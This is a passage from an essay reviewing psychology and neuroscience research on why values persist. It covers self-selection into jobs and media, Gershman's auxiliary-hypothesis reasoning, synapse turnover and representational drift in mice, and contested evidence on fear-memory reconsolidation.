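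Their data came from people born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973, who took a personality test at 18 and again at 26, when 910 of them also described their work. Those who had liked leading others at 18 were slightly more likely to have power over staff and pay at 26 (a correlation of 0.11), and people with such power tended to have become fonder of leading (a standardised coefficient of 0.20). More traditional 18-year-olds were more involved in their work at 26 (0.21), and people who were more involved tended to have become more traditional (0.19). Roberts and his colleagues examined 98 pairings of a trait with a work experience. In 81 of them, either the trait predicted the experience and the experience went with a change in the trait, or neither happened.

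Measurement error could produce some of this match. The test at 18 measures traditionalism imperfectly, so a person's later job gives extra information about how traditional she already was, which can look like change. Given the reliability of the traditionalism scale, error alone would produce a coefficient of about 0.09, a little under half of the 0.19. The rest may be real change, but the study measured work and the second set of traits at the same age, so the change in personality could have come first. The effects were also modest, and they concern traits, while values could respond to work differently.

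### Choosing a setting and adapting to it

Police officers might value conformity because the job attracts people who already do (self-selection) or because the job teaches it (socialization). In *Value Stability and Change during Self-Chosen Life Transitions*, Bardi, Buchanan and colleagues tried to separate the two by measuring people's values near the start of a life transition and again later.

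English police trainees first answered a questionnaire about their values in the second week of training, before they had worked alongside experienced officers. They already valued conformity and power more, and self-direction less, than 912 people of similar age in a national survey. Nine months later, their work had included making arrests and spending time in prisons, but their average ratings of the ten values had not changed significantly. Only 39 trainees answered both times, so the study could easily have missed a shift smaller than about half a standard deviation. Averages can also hide opposite changes in individuals. How trainees ranked against each other on security at the start barely predicted how they ranked nine months later (a correlation of 0.12), perhaps because police work made some care more about safety and others less.

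A second study followed 131 psychology students and 65 business students through three annual surveys. From the start, the psychology students gave more weight to benevolence and universalism, and less to power, than the business students did. Applicants who were fairly sure of their choice of subject showed the same differences 8 to 11 months before their courses began, so the first weeks of university can't have caused them. Over the next two years, neither group moved further towards the values of its future profession. However, psychology students who were considering a career in management by their third year had come to value power more. The career plan might have caused this change, or the change might have led them to consider management.

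Bardi and colleagues suggest that people can usually keep a value that a new setting doesn't reward, because they can pursue it elsewhere. A police officer who values self-direction can find it in a hobby, or look for a post designing training programmes. A new job alone would then give people little reason to change most of their values, especially if they chose the job partly to suit those values.

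### Choosing what to hear

People also choose what to read, watch and listen to. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) combined the results of studies of these choices. In a typical study, volunteers state an opinion or make a decision, then choose articles from a list in which half support their position and half oppose it. The average preference for supporting material was 0.36 standard deviations. *Preference-driven biases in decision makers' information search and evaluation* converts this into 1.92 supporting items for every opposing one, so about a third of the items people chose opposed their position.

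The preference was stronger when the issue touched on people's values, where it would do the most to keep those values stable. But it reversed when opposing material was useful for a current goal. For example, volunteers who expect to debate tend to choose more of their opponents' arguments. The nurse might study the case against counting if she had to defend the practice to a manager who wanted to scrap it.

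Deliberate avoidance of opposing views may matter less than where people live and whom they know. Hart and colleagues cite a 1965 review by Freedman and Sears, which found that people in everyday life mostly meet information that agrees with their views because their surroundings contain more of it. When laboratory volunteers could choose freely, the results were as likely to contradict a preference for such information as to confirm it. Choosing a spouse or an occupation can therefore affect which views a person hears for years, as may have happened to the Bennington women who married and befriended people who shared their politics.

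### Explaining away what doesn't fit

People still encounter contrary evidence, but they can learn from it without revising what matters most to them. *How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018) distinguishes a central hypothesis from auxiliary hypotheses, the supporting assumptions that connect it to what people observe. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, Le Verrier and Adams kept the theory and proposed an unseen planet, and astronomers then found Neptune. Le Verrier later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain oddities in Mercury's orbit, but no such planet exists.

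Gershman uses probability theory to work out how a rational person would share the blame. Suppose an observation *d* shows that a central belief *h* and an auxiliary belief *a* can't both be true, but gives no other information. Then:

P(*h* given *d*) = P(*h*) × [1 − P(*a* given *h*)] ÷ [1 − P(*a* given *h*) × P(*h*)]

Say the nurse is 90% sure that careful counting prevents losses and 50% sure that the warehouse's stock records are accurate. She counts everything for a month, and the records show heavy losses anyway. Her confidence in counting falls only to 82%, while her confidence in the records falls to 9% (assuming her two beliefs were independent). If she had been 95% sure of the records, her confidence in counting would have fallen to 31%.

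This protection weakens if each setback needs a new excuse. After a second and third setback, each involving a different assumption that she was 50% sure of, her confidence in counting would fall to 69% and then 53%. But once she distrusts the records, she can dismiss every later report that relies on them without a new excuse.

Gershman applies similar reasoning to a 1979 experiment in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies, one finding that it deterred crime and the other that it didn't. Both groups became more convinced of their original view, which would make sense if they suspected researchers of bias. He acknowledges that motivated reasoning, or believing what one would like to be true, could also explain many such results. Mandelbaum favours an explanation of that sort, arguing that people update beliefs to maintain a "psychological immune system".

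Either process could protect factual beliefs, but a value isn't true or false, so evidence can't refute it in the same way. It can still weaken beliefs that support a value, such as the belief that honest people usually do well. Chan's *What happens after we solve continual learning?* places fundamental values among the inner beliefs that people hold most tightly, but no experiment described here tested this claim.

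### How much self-selection could preserve

A simple model shows how much the choice of experience could matter. Suppose that each year a value moves a fraction η of the way towards that year's experience. A share *s* of the experience mirrors the person's current value, and the rest reflects the surrounding norm:

experience = *s* × value + (1 − *s*) × norm

new value = value + η × (experience − value)

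Substituting the first equation into the second gives the gap between the person and the norm:

new gap = old gap × [1 − η(1 − *s*)]

Suppose the nurse cares more about saving than the people around her, and η is 0.1. If none of her experience mirrors her value (*s* = 0), the gap shrinks by 10% a year, and 12% of it remains after twenty years. If *s* is 0.8, the gap shrinks by 2% a year and 67% remains, even though she is just as changeable. If she chose supporting and opposing experience in the proportions Hart and colleagues found for information, about half the gap would remain after twenty years.

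At *s* = 1, nothing pulls her value towards the norm or back to its starting point. Random events, such as a theft or a lucky bet, could each shift it a little, and these shifts would accumulate. Friends who always agreed with her would drift with her. On-policy data, which an AI model produces for its own training, raises a similar concern.

Real friends and employers don't change their views whenever she does. If she chose them at thirty, they may keep reflecting the value she had then, which would help keep her close to it. The table compares these cases, with drift measured in multiples of one year's typical shock.

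| What her experience reflects | Gap left after 20 years | Typical drift from shocks after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Only the norm | 12% | 2.3 |
| Her current value (80%) and the norm (20%) | 67% | 3.7 |
| Only her current value | 100% | 4.5 |
| Her value at thirty (80%) and the norm (20%) | 82% | 2.3 |

The anchored case best fits the settled baselines that Kiley and Vaisey found in surveys. But even in that case only a tenth of a shock fades each year, whereas many of the survey answers returned to baseline within two years. Measurement error, or some mechanism in the brain, would have to explain the faster return. Nobody has measured η or *s* for a human value, so the model shows what self-selection could do, but we can't use it to estimate the size of the effect.

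### When someone else changes the experience

If the experiences people choose keep them as they are, changing those experiences should change them. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested this with political news in *Consuming Cross-cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (2025). They recruited 763 regular viewers of the conservative channel Fox News. The viewers were 54 years old on average (Lempinen, *When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too*, 2022), and 92% called themselves Republicans (CJR, 2022). In September 2020, Broockman and Kalla offered 304 of them, chosen at random, $15 an hour to watch CNN instead, and used quizzes to check that they did. The paid viewers watched 5.8 hours of CNN a week for nearly four weeks (Lempinen, 2022). The other 459 didn't change their viewing habits (*Changing the channel*, Yale Alumni Magazine).

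Three days after the payments ended, the paid viewers were more supportive of voting by mail and more critical of Donald Trump than the others. They were also more likely to think that Fox would not report a mistake by Trump. But they remained firmly conservative, and their attitudes to race, climate and policing hardly changed. This resembles Gershman's pattern, in which peripheral beliefs change before central ones.

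Two months later, most of the viewers had gone back to Fox, and Lempinen reports that their old opinions had returned almost completely. The initial shifts show that middle-aged partisans could still learn from news they would not have chosen. Their return to old opinions fits self-selection, but it would also fit a settled baseline that people return to whatever they watch. Paying some viewers to stay with CNN for a year would help to distinguish these explanations. The experiment measured opinions about current events rather than values, and a month of television may be far too little to change a value.

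Migration changes much more of a person's life. In their third study, Bardi and colleagues surveyed 151 Poles within three months of their arrival in Britain and twice more over the next 18 months. The newcomers already differed from people in Poland on six of the eight values where self-selection predicted a difference. For example, they valued self-direction and stimulation more, and tradition and conformity less.

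The overall difference between their values and those of British people of similar age then fell from 0.31 to 0.16. Bardi and colleagues label these figures *d*, which usually means a difference in standard deviations, but their test statistics imply that the figures are shares of variance, so the initial difference was large.

The individual values give weaker support. Only two changed significantly. Self-direction began close to the British level and rose past it. Power rose towards the British level, but people in Poland valued power even more than the British did, so the migrants might have been returning to the priorities they grew up with. The analysis also left out migrants who had gone back to Poland, who may have adapted least. Migrants' values also don't always move closer to those of their hosts. Bardi and colleagues cite a study of Ingrian Finns who came to value security more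 after moving from Russia to Finland, probably because migrants feel less secure. Finns themselves don't rate security especially highly.

Bardi and colleagues describe a 2012 study by Jackson and others in which less agreeable people were more likely to choose military service, and became even less agreeable after joining. The change appeared within nine months, among recruits who lived on the premises and whose training took up nearly the whole day. But these recruits had chosen to serve, as the Poles had chosen to move, and agreeableness is a personality trait, not a value. Bardi and colleagues call for studies of transitions that people did not choose, which would test the view more directly.

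### What shared genes could explain

Genes might produce much of this pattern without experience playing a part. Suppose they make someone cautious and also draw her to cautious work. She would stay cautious and stay in the job, but losing the job would not change how cautious she is. This is consistent with Scarr and McCartney's theory, in which genes act both directly and through experience. The starting differences among police trainees and students can't distinguish between these two routes, and neither can the link between early traits and later jobs in Dunedin.

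Genes can't explain the Fox result, because random assignment makes the two groups genetically similar on average. A person's genes stay the same after a move, so they can't by themselves explain why the Poles' average values shifted over 18 months. Genes are harder to rule out in the Dunedin study, where inherited differences in how people mature between 18 and 26 could have influenced both their jobs and how their traits changed. Comparing identical twins in different jobs would help. If the twin with more power at work became fonder of leading, genes could not explain the difference.

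Genes and self-selection could also work together, with genes keeping a value stable partly by leading a person to settings that support it. Researchers could then distinguish this indirect effect from a direct genetic one only when the person could no longer choose her surroundings. A value that her genes maintained directly would last for years under those conditions, while one that depended on chosen surroundings would begin to move towards the norm.

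## Whether a stable value needs stable synapses

The explanations so far make different predictions about the nurse's synapses. If her caution lasted because the synapses behind it became hard to change, many of those she had at thirty should remain at fifty. If replay or a well-chosen job kept renewing it, the original synapses could all be gone. Researchers can't check this in her, but they can watch synapses form and disappear in mice.

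### How long synapses last

Researchers usually track dendritic spines, tiny bumps on a nerve cell's branches. Most synapses that excite a cell sit on a spine, so a spine's lifetime is a good guide to its synapse's lifetime.

Yang, Pan and Gan (2009), in *Stably maintained dendritic spines are associated with lifelong memories*, imaged spines in living mice through the skull with a microscope. In the part of the cortex that handles whisker touch, 86% of the spines seen in four-month-old adults were still there five months later. In mice with more stimulating cages, the figure was 83%. From these and longer recordings, they estimated that about 90% of adult spines last 71 to 90 months on average, at least twice as long as a mouse usually lives.

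Spines in the hippocampus don't last nearly as long. Attardo, Fitzgerald and Schnitzer (2015), in *Impermanence of dendritic spines in live adult CA1 hippocampus*, implanted a tiny lens in mice and imaged the same branches every three days for up to about six weeks. Spines are so crowded there that 29% of those that looked single were two or three. This makes spines seem more durable than they are, because a merged group disappears only when all its members do. After correcting for this, the team found that the data best fitted a population with no permanent spines and an average lifetime of about 10 days, though they couldn't rule out a small permanent group. With a 10-day average, only 5% would survive a month. When the team applied the same method to another group's data from the cortex, 50 to 60% of spines seemed permanent and the rest lasted about five days.

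Even a cortical synapse that is stable by the standards of a mouse may not last long enough to explain a human value. If the nurse's spines lasted only as long as Yang and colleagues estimated for mice, between 3% and 6% of those she had at thirty would remain at fifty. Human spines may last much longer, and the mouse lifetimes are extrapolations.

### Steady behaviour while cells change roles

Turnover matters less if each new synapse does the same job as the one it replaces, so researchers have also checked whether individual cells keep their roles. In many brain areas, cells' roles change gradually while behaviour stays the same, a process called representational drift. Van der Veldt and colleagues restrict the term to changes that accumulate, which excludes the passing effects of tiredness or attention.

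In *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017) recorded drift in five mice over about a month. Each mouse ran through a virtual T-shaped maze, where white or black walls at the start indicated whether to turn left or right at the end for a reward. The mice had already learned the task and mostly kept performing it at the same high level. They also did well on the first few trials each day, so they weren't forgetting the task overnight and relearning it.

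The cells were much less steady. On a typical day, the activity of about 29% of active cells in the posterior parietal cortex, an area that helps turn sights into movements, indicated which kind of trial the mouse was on. Only about 2% of these cells did so on every day that the researchers could identify them. Driscoll and colleagues also modelled how each cell's activity depended on the mouse's running, position and other features of the task. Over 10 to 20 days, this relationship stayed consistent in only about 7% of cells.

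The mice needed this part of the brain to do the task. When the researchers silenced it in a separate group, performance fell from about 85% correct to just above chance, even weeks after the mice had learned the task. So the drift was not confined to cells the mice could do the task without.

Two of the mice then learned to respond to new wall patterns while still performing well on the old ones. Cells that responded to the new patterns were especially likely to have responded to the old ones within the past ten days. Yet the brain activity associated with the old patterns changed no faster from day to day than before. New learning therefore used some of the same cells as old learning without disrupting what the mice had already learned, though the old and new tasks were very similar.

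### A lasting minority of synapses

One explanation is that most synapses are temporary and a few permanent ones store the memory. This explanation is the closest to the models in which synapses become resistant to change.

Yang and colleagues found some evidence for it when they taught mice to stay on a rotating rod that kept speeding up. Two days of training increased the formation of new spines in the motor cortex, but more than three-quarters of new spines disappeared within two weeks. How well a mouse performed on day 7 correlated closely with the number of early new spines that had survived to that day (0.93), but not with the total number of new spines (−0.13). Mice that had trained at one month old still had the skill at four months, although they had lost about 30% of their spines. More of the same training produced no significant increase in new spines, but training them to run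 backwards did.

Yang and colleagues estimate that only about 0.04% of all spines are new ones that form during two days of learning and last for life. That is still around two million spines in a mouse's cortex. But the long-term figures depend on very small counts, such as two of 42 new spines lasting three months in the motor cortex. A correlation also can't show that the surviving spines held the skill, since mice that learned better might have kept more spines for some other reason.

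The maze results don't fit this explanation very well. For most of each trial, the steadiest cells indicated the correct turn less reliably than the least steady ones. They indicated it well only near the end, as the mouse turned. But silencing the area in the first half of a trial greatly impaired performance, while silencing it in the second half had no significant effect. The mice therefore seem to have relied on the area mainly when its less steady cells carried more of the information. Still, a cell can change its activity while keeping most of its synapses, and the two studies looked at different areas and layers of the cortex.

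### Changes that leave the output the same

Another explanation is that many combinations of synapses produce the same behaviour, and the brain drifts from one to another. The simplest example is a network with two weights in a row:

output = *w*₁ × *w*₂ × input

With weights of (2, 3), an input of 1 gives an output of 6. Weights of (6, 1) give the same output, for this and every other input. The network can move gradually from one setting to the other, through (3, 2) and (4, 1.5), without changing its output for any input. Someone who saw only the weights might still think the network had learned something new.

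The output stays the same only if the changes offset each other. If the first weight rises from 2 to 6 and the second stays at 3, the output triples. The settings (2, 3) and (6, 1) both give 6, but they respond differently to later disturbances. Taking 0.5 off the second weight lowers the output to 5 at (2, 3) and to 3 at (6, 1). So drift that doesn't affect behaviour today can still make that behaviour more fragile.

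Larger networks have far more room for harmless change. If 1,000 cells feed one output cell through fixed connections, their activity can vary in 999 independent ways without affecting the output. A random change is therefore mostly harmless, even if no mechanism steers it. Driscoll and colleagues think this partly explains their results. Many cells gained or lost a preference for one kind of trial, but only about 5% switched from one kind to the other. When a cell loses its preference, it weakens the signal for one kind of trial without strengthening the signal for the other. A fixed rule for reading the cells could therefore still identify the trial more often than chance, but it became less accurate over time.

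Rule, Loback and colleagues (2020), in *Stable task information from an unstable neural population*, tested how much of the stability this explains by reanalysing data from four of the mice. They estimated each mouse's position, speed and direction from a weighted sum of its cells' activity. A single set of weights for all days worked better than it would have if the cells had drifted at random. But it did worse than weights fitted to each day separately, and some of the drift affected the combinations of cells that carried this information. So harmless drift explains only part of the stability, and the harmful drift would accumulate if nothing corrected it.

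Some researchers look for stability in the relations between activity patterns instead. Eppler, Kaschube and Rumpel (2025), in *Statistical learning and representational drift*, compare drift to turning a chess pawn with a circle of dots drawn on it. Every dot moves, but the distances between the dots stay the same. In the auditory cortex of mice, individual cells changed their responses to 15 tones over several days, while the similarities between the tones' overall patterns stayed largely the same. According to *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, a June 2026 study, earlier work found that drift within single areas was consistent with changes of this kind. But another part of the brain that kept interpreting the activity in the old way would get the wrong answer, so it would have to adjust as the patterns drifted.

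### Continual repair

The remaining explanation is that the brain keeps learning a task after performance has stopped improving, and that this learning corrects the damage done by drift. In the analysis by Rule and colleagues, changing the readout weights by about 12 to 25% per session was enough to match the accuracy of weights refitted each day. They also showed that a simple learning rule could make suitable changes using only each synapse's own strength and the latest error in the output. In the University of Cambridge's *Study proposes how changes in the neural code unlock brain's 'inner learning'*, Michael Rule compares the result to how a language changes over time while people keep expressing the same ideas in it.

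Repair may be easier than these figures suggest. Micou and O'Leary (2026), in *Statistics of cortical representational drift can enable robust readout*, found that drift in mice doesn't look like a steady accumulation of small random steps. If a few cells change abruptly while the rest stay stable, a readout can use the stable cells to detect which ones have changed.

Other researchers have modelled how learning could cause drift as well as correct it. One such model comes from Qin and colleagues at the Flatiron Institute and Harvard (Simons Foundation, 2023). Eppler and colleagues report that in this model, continued Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between cells that are active together, kept the readout of a task stable while individual cells drifted.

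Eppler and colleagues go further and propose that the brain needs such learning even when its surroundings don't change. Synapses change at random even without any activity, so similarities between patterns would gradually change unless something stabilized them. They suggest that animals keep relearning the regularities of their surroundings, which act as a fixed reference. They cite a study by Bauer and colleagues in which depriving mice of normal sight changed the direction of drift in the visual cortex but not the amount, as if experience steered changes that would have happened anyway.

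The evidence for repair is mostly indirect. The calculations show that modest learning would be enough for repair, but not that the brain does it. A proper test would have to block the learning without blocking the behaviour, then check whether performance declined.

A small model shows what repair would mean for behaviour that is rarely tested. Suppose random changes in synapses push some behaviour slightly off course each day, and experience corrects a fraction *r* of the accumulated error:

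new error = (1 − *r*) × old error + today's random shift

The table gives the typical error after twenty years, in multiples of one day's typical shift.

| How experience corrects the behaviour | Typical error after 20 years |
|---|---|
| Never | 85 |
| 10% of the error, every day | 2.3 |
| Half of the error, once a year | 22 (just before the correction) |

On these assumptions, the nurse's habit of counting would change little because she counts every working day, but her honesty under serious temptation would change much more if she faced it only once a year. Driscoll and colleagues similarly think that an animal could lose learned associations if it doesn't practise them for a long time. Short breaks may do little harm, though. In *A persistent prefrontal reference frame across time and task rules*, mice that spent a week away from a task showed no more change in their prefrontal cells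 than mice that had practised it daily.

### How much of the drift is real

When several teams first reported drift about two decades ago, many neuroscientists thought it was a recording error, because an electrode that slips slightly may start recording a different cell. Some still thought so in April 2023, when about 100 researchers met in Virginia, according to The Transmitter's *What 'drifting representations' reveal about the brain*. In a poll before the talks, five of them attributed drift largely to measurement problems or weak statistics, but by the end of the meeting nobody was still sure of that.

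Driscoll and colleagues tried to avoid confusing one cell with another by matching each cell to its neighbours from day to day, checking the matches by eye and excluding days when they weren't confident. They also compared trials in which the mice had behaved most alike with trials in which they had behaved least alike. Activity differed much less between these trials than it did over time.

Small changes in behaviour are harder to rule out. Yuan, Serences and Aoi (2026), in *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift*, had fourteen adults look freely at photographs in six sessions over about three weeks. The longer the gap between two sessions, the more people changed where they looked in the same picture. The researchers then dimmed the parts of each picture that a person had looked at less and fed the results to an artificial vision network. The network's internal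 activity drifted at every level they measured, even though its weights were fixed.

They didn't record brain activity, so they showed only that shifting gaze could produce apparent drift, not how much of the observed drift it explains. But their objection applies to the maze study, whose model of behaviour included running and position but not eye movements. Drift doesn't seem to disappear altogether when researchers control more tightly what animals sense. Morris's *Your Brain Maps the Same Path Differently Every Time* describes work by Daniel Dombeck's laboratory that found drift in the hippocampus of mice even in stable surroundings that engaged several senses.

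Drift is also far from universal. Van der Veldt and colleagues report that it is greatest in the hippocampus, marked in areas that combine information, and usually slower in areas that deal directly with senses or movement. In monkeys, cells that respond to faces can keep responding most strongly to the same stimuli for months. The Transmitter's *head direction cells stably orient mice to outside world* reports that mouse cells that track head direction also drift very little. A brain can therefore keep some cells' responses steady, and may do so where other areas depend on them.

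### Applying this to values

No study has tracked the neurons behind a human value. The maze study followed a choice between left and right for a month, whereas a value such as honesty guides many kinds of decisions for decades. Values might depend on unusually stable cells, in which case we could learn little about them from drift elsewhere. If they don't, the neural activity behind a value probably has less room to change harmlessly, because a change that doesn't affect one decision may alter another.

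Repair also needs something to measure errors against. A mouse that turns the wrong way gets no reward, and that rule stays the same however much its brain changes. The nurse can't rely on her own standards to correct her conduct if they drift along with it, so she would need a steadier reference, such as written procedures or old friends. If her surroundings rewarded carelessness, repair would presumably make her more careless.

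These doubts concern how values in particular last. They don't affect the more general finding that behaviour can stay the same while parameters change. The two-weight network proves this for artificial networks, since its weights can move from (2, 3) to (6, 1) without changing what it does. The evidence from brains is less complete, but mice performed a learned task steadily for weeks while most of the cells in a brain area they needed for the task changed their roles.

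## Whether recalling a memory or belief opens it to change

The nurse draws on her caution almost every working day. If replay and repair maintain values, using her caution protects it, because each careful count is practice. But some experiments on fear suggest that recalling a memory may make it changeable for a few hours. The brain then has to stabilise it again, a process called reconsolidation. If values work the same way, the ones people draw on most often should also be the most open to change.

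### The founding experiment

Cells have to make new proteins to consolidate a memory, and many neuroscientists assumed that this happened only once. In 2000, Karim Nader, Glenn Schafe and Joseph LeDoux tested whether an older memory could become fragile again, in what *The surprising subtleties of changing fear memory* calls a landmark study. It had four steps:

1. Rats heard a tone and received a shock, after which they froze when they heard the tone.
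2. A day later, the researchers played the tone without a shock, to remind the rats of what they had learned.
3. Shortly afterwards, they put anisomycin, a drug that stops cells from making new proteins, into the part of the amygdala where the brain is thought to store learned fear.
4. They played the tone again, either four hours or 24 hours later.

At four hours the rats still froze, so the drug hadn't simply stopped them from showing fear. At 24 hours they froze much less. Rats that received the drug without a reminder kept their fear, so the drug alone didn't damage the stored memory. Rats that received it six hours after the reminder also kept their fear, which suggests the memory had stabilised again by then. The drug worked just as well when the reminder came 14 days after the shock, by which time the first consolidation should have been over.

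But the rats may not have lost the memory permanently. *Memory retrieval, reconsolidation, and extinction* describes a study in which anisomycin given after recall weakened animals' fear the next day but not 21 days later. *Acute but Not Permanent Effects of Propranolol on Fear Memory Expression* (Chalkia, Weermeijer and colleagues, 2019) cites animal experiments in which a second dose of the drug brought the memory back. Those animals may have kept the memory but been able to recall it only in the drugged state in which they had last stored it.

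### Attempts to change fear in people

Anisomycin isn't safe for people, so researchers have looked for safer ways to intervene after a reminder. One is extinction, in which someone repeatedly encounters something they fear and nothing bad happens. Extinction reduces fear, but the fear often returns, apparently because the brain stores the safe experience as a second memory that competes with the first. In *Preventing the return of fear in humans using reconsolidation update mechanisms* (2010), Schiller, Monfils and colleagues tested whether extinction soon after a reminder would change the original memory instead.

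Sixty-five volunteers saw two coloured squares, one of which came with a mild shock 38% of the time. The researchers measured fear by skin conductance, which rises with sweating. The next day, everyone went through extinction, in which the squares appeared without shocks. One group had seen the shock-linked square again ten minutes before extinction, another had seen it six hours before, and a third had no reminder. On the third day, fear returned in the six-hour and no-reminder groups but not in the ten-minute group. About a year later, the researchers gave 19 of the volunteers four shocks without warning and showed them the squares again. Fear returned among the 11 from the other two groups but not among the eight from the ten-minute group.

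In *Beyond extinction*, Kindt, Soeter and Vervliet (2009) used propranolol, a common heart drug that blocks some effects of adrenaline and noradrenaline. Their 60 volunteers learned that one of two spider pictures predicted a shock. A day later, 20 took propranolol and saw the shock-linked picture once as a reminder, 20 took a placebo and saw it, and 20 took propranolol without seeing it. On the third day, the researchers played a loud noise and measured how hard people blinked. The placebo group and the group without a reminder blinked harder when they were looking at the shock-linked picture, which is a sign of fear. The group given both the drug and the reminder did not, even after further shocks, although they still expected a shock from that picture as much as the others did.

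### Failed replications and conflicting reviews

Chalkia, Schroyens and colleagues (2020), in *No persistent attenuation of fear memories in humans*, repeated the main part of the extinction experiment as a registered report, meaning the journal agreed to publish the result before anyone knew it. They recruited 246 people and could analyse 124, split evenly between a ten-minute reminder and no reminder. The original had 42 people in the same two groups. Fear returned in both groups, slightly more in the one that had the reminder. By the usual 95% standard, their figures rule out a benefit from the reminder larger than about 0.2 standard deviations. A 2016 meta-analysis by Kredlow and colleagues had estimated the average benefit in human fear experiments at 0.53.

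The replication also exposed a problem in the original study. Schiller and colleagues had reported leaving out six people. The journal editors McIntosh and Chambers (2020) explain in *The three R's of scientific integrity* that the team had actually left out about half the people who enrolled, based on "a judgment call" after the first day or two of data. When the replicators reanalysed the original data, they got results resembling the published ones only if they made the same exclusions. They also couldn't reproduce the key result of a second experiment, in which fear had seemed to disappear only for the one square people had been reminded of. McIntosh and Chambers think the 2010 study should no longer count as evidence either way.

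Other studies of the same method have had mixed results. According to *A systematic review of spontaneous recovery in human fear conditioning*, only a minority of later studies have replicated the effect. A 2025 paper, *Dissociable memory modulation mechanisms facilitate fear amnesia at different timescales*, reports three experiments, with 57, 79 and 75 people, that support it. But the fear disappeared so soon after extinction that something other than reconsolidation may have been responsible.

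Propranolol has a similar record. Kindt's own laboratory has failed several times to repeat its early success. For example, Bos, Beckers and Kindt (2014), in *Noradrenergic Blockade of Memory Reconsolidation*, tested 44 people and found no reduction in fear. Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues (2022), in *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation*, found none in 91 people.

Reviewers who pool the propranolol studies also disagree. Pigeon, Lonergan and colleagues, in *Impairing memory reconsolidation with propranolol in healthy and clinical samples*, call the effect "robust" and well replicated. Steenen, van Westrhenen and colleagues (2022) responded with a corrected analysis that found no effect on traumatic memories. The most recent review covers 100 studies of drugs and unpleasant memories in healthy people, including 19 on propranolol. It finds "solid evidence" that propranolol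 affects reconsolidation, according to the University of Bonn's *New Review Article on Drugs Targeting Human Aversive Memory* (2026). The drug might work on mild fears learned in a laboratory but not on traumatic ones. Pooled results can also mislead if failures go unpublished. Schroyens, Sigwald and colleagues (2020), in *Reactivation-Dependent Amnesia for Contextual Fear Memories*, found signs of unpublished failures in research on fear of places.

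### Surprise, age and strength

Many researchers who accept reconsolidation explain the failures by boundary conditions, the circumstances that determine whether recall opens a memory to change. The most prominent is surprise, or prediction error, the difference between what someone expected and what happened. If events match the memory, it doesn't need updating.

Stemerding and colleagues describe an earlier experiment from their laboratory that supports this. Volunteers learned that a shock followed every second showing of a picture. The next day, they saw the picture one, two or four times without a shock and then took propranolol.

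| Showings without a shock | Surprises | Fear on the third day |
|---|---|---|
| One | None, because the first showing never brought a shock | Still present |
| Two | One | Much reduced |
| Four | More than one | Still present |

If this is right, a reminder opens a memory to change only within a narrow range of surprise. A reminder that brings no surprise leaves the memory closed to change, and too much surprise seems to keep it closed or close it again.

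*Preventing fear return in humans* lists other proposed conditions for whether recall opens a memory to change, including the memory's age and strength, the length of the reminder and whether the reminder happens in a different setting. Researchers generally expect old or strong memories to be harder to open to change. In Nader's rats, though, it made no difference whether the memory was one day or 14 days old.

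Researchers can use these boundary conditions to explain away almost any failure. Nobody can observe a memory becoming changeable in a living person, so researchers infer it when a drug or extinction later works. When the treatment fails, they can say that the memory never became changeable. Gershman described this pattern, in which people protect a central hypothesis by blaming a supporting assumption. Chalkia and colleagues argue that looking for boundary conditions makes sense only after a direct replication has confirmed the original result, and theirs did not.

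A fairer test specifies the conditions in advance, as Stemerding and colleagues did in their 2022 study. They predicted that propranolol would reduce fear only in people who had one surprise. The prediction failed, but the result is hard to interpret because the two groups that should have stayed afraid didn't show clear fear on the third day either. The volunteers also saw abstract patterns instead of the original spider and gun, and they received clearer instructions about when to expect a shock.

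### From fear to facts, attitudes and values

All of these human experiments measured sweating or blinking. In the propranolol study, people lost a fear response but still believed that the picture predicted a shock. So even a reliable effect on fear wouldn't show that recall opens beliefs to change.

Other experiments tested factual memory. The 2025 review *Controlling unwanted memories* describes one by Hupbach and colleagues, in which people learned a set of 20 objects and, two days later, a second set. Some were reminded of the first set just before learning the second. When everyone tried to recall the first set two days after that, those who had been reminded mixed in objects from the second. The review also describes a study by St Jacques and Schacter, who used photographs to remind people of a museum visit and then showed them pictures from a different tour. It presents both studies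 as signs that recalled memories take in new information. But the reminder might instead have linked the two sets of objects, so that people later confused which object belonged to which set, while the original memory stayed unchanged.

None of these experiments and reviews tested whether recalling an attitude or value makes it more open to lasting change. Researchers might test this properly by asking people how much they value security and then giving them a surprising experience that conflicts with their answer. One group would have the experience ten minutes after the question, another six hours after it, and a third without having been asked. The researchers would measure everyone's values again a year later. In Visser and Krosnick's telephone surveys, people stated an opinion and immediately heard a challenge to it, but no comparison group heard the challenge hours later.

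Panel studies offer weak evidence that recall alone doesn't make attitudes much easier to change. Every survey makes people recall their views, yet Kiley and Vaisey found that most changed answers drifted back towards a baseline. But the interviewers didn't follow the questions with anything surprising, so even researchers who believe in reconsolidation would expect little change.

A value is also unlikely to be stored as a single memory. The nurse's caution probably depends on memories of many episodes, along with habits and general beliefs. Even if recalling one miscounted dose made that memory changeable, the rest could still keep her cautious.

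### Whether therapy works this way

Some therapists claim much more. In a 2025 blog post, the practice Get Therapy Birmingham calls reconsolidation the "hidden mechanism" that makes therapy work. If that were true, it would matter for values, because therapists also try to change how patients see themselves and others.

The evidence doesn't support the broad claim that recalling a memory or belief opens it to change. In exposure therapy, a standard treatment for phobias, patients face what they fear until the fear subsides. According to *Re-encountering the phobic cue within days after a reconsolidation intervention is crucial*, a 2025 study of spider phobia, the dominant explanation is that exposure builds a memory of safety that competes with the fear memory. Many patients relapse, according to the same paper, especially under stress or away from the place of treatment. We would expect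 such relapses if the fear memory had survived, but they would be hard to explain if therapy had rewritten it.

Treatments designed to use reconsolidation have had uneven results. In a randomised trial with dental patients, *Perioperative Propranolol Against Dental Anxiety* found that propranolol reduced anxiety no more than a placebo did. It also notes that in early studies of post-traumatic stress disorder, patients who recalled their trauma improved whether they took the drug or a placebo, so blocking reconsolidation can't have been the only cause. A 2026 review, *Mapping memory at scale*, describes the results of randomised trials for the disorder as mixed.

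Even clear evidence that a treatment works would not show how it works. A patient who feels less ashamed after describing a painful event might have altered the memory, formed a competing one, or found a better way to interpret what happened.

### What frequent use would do to a value

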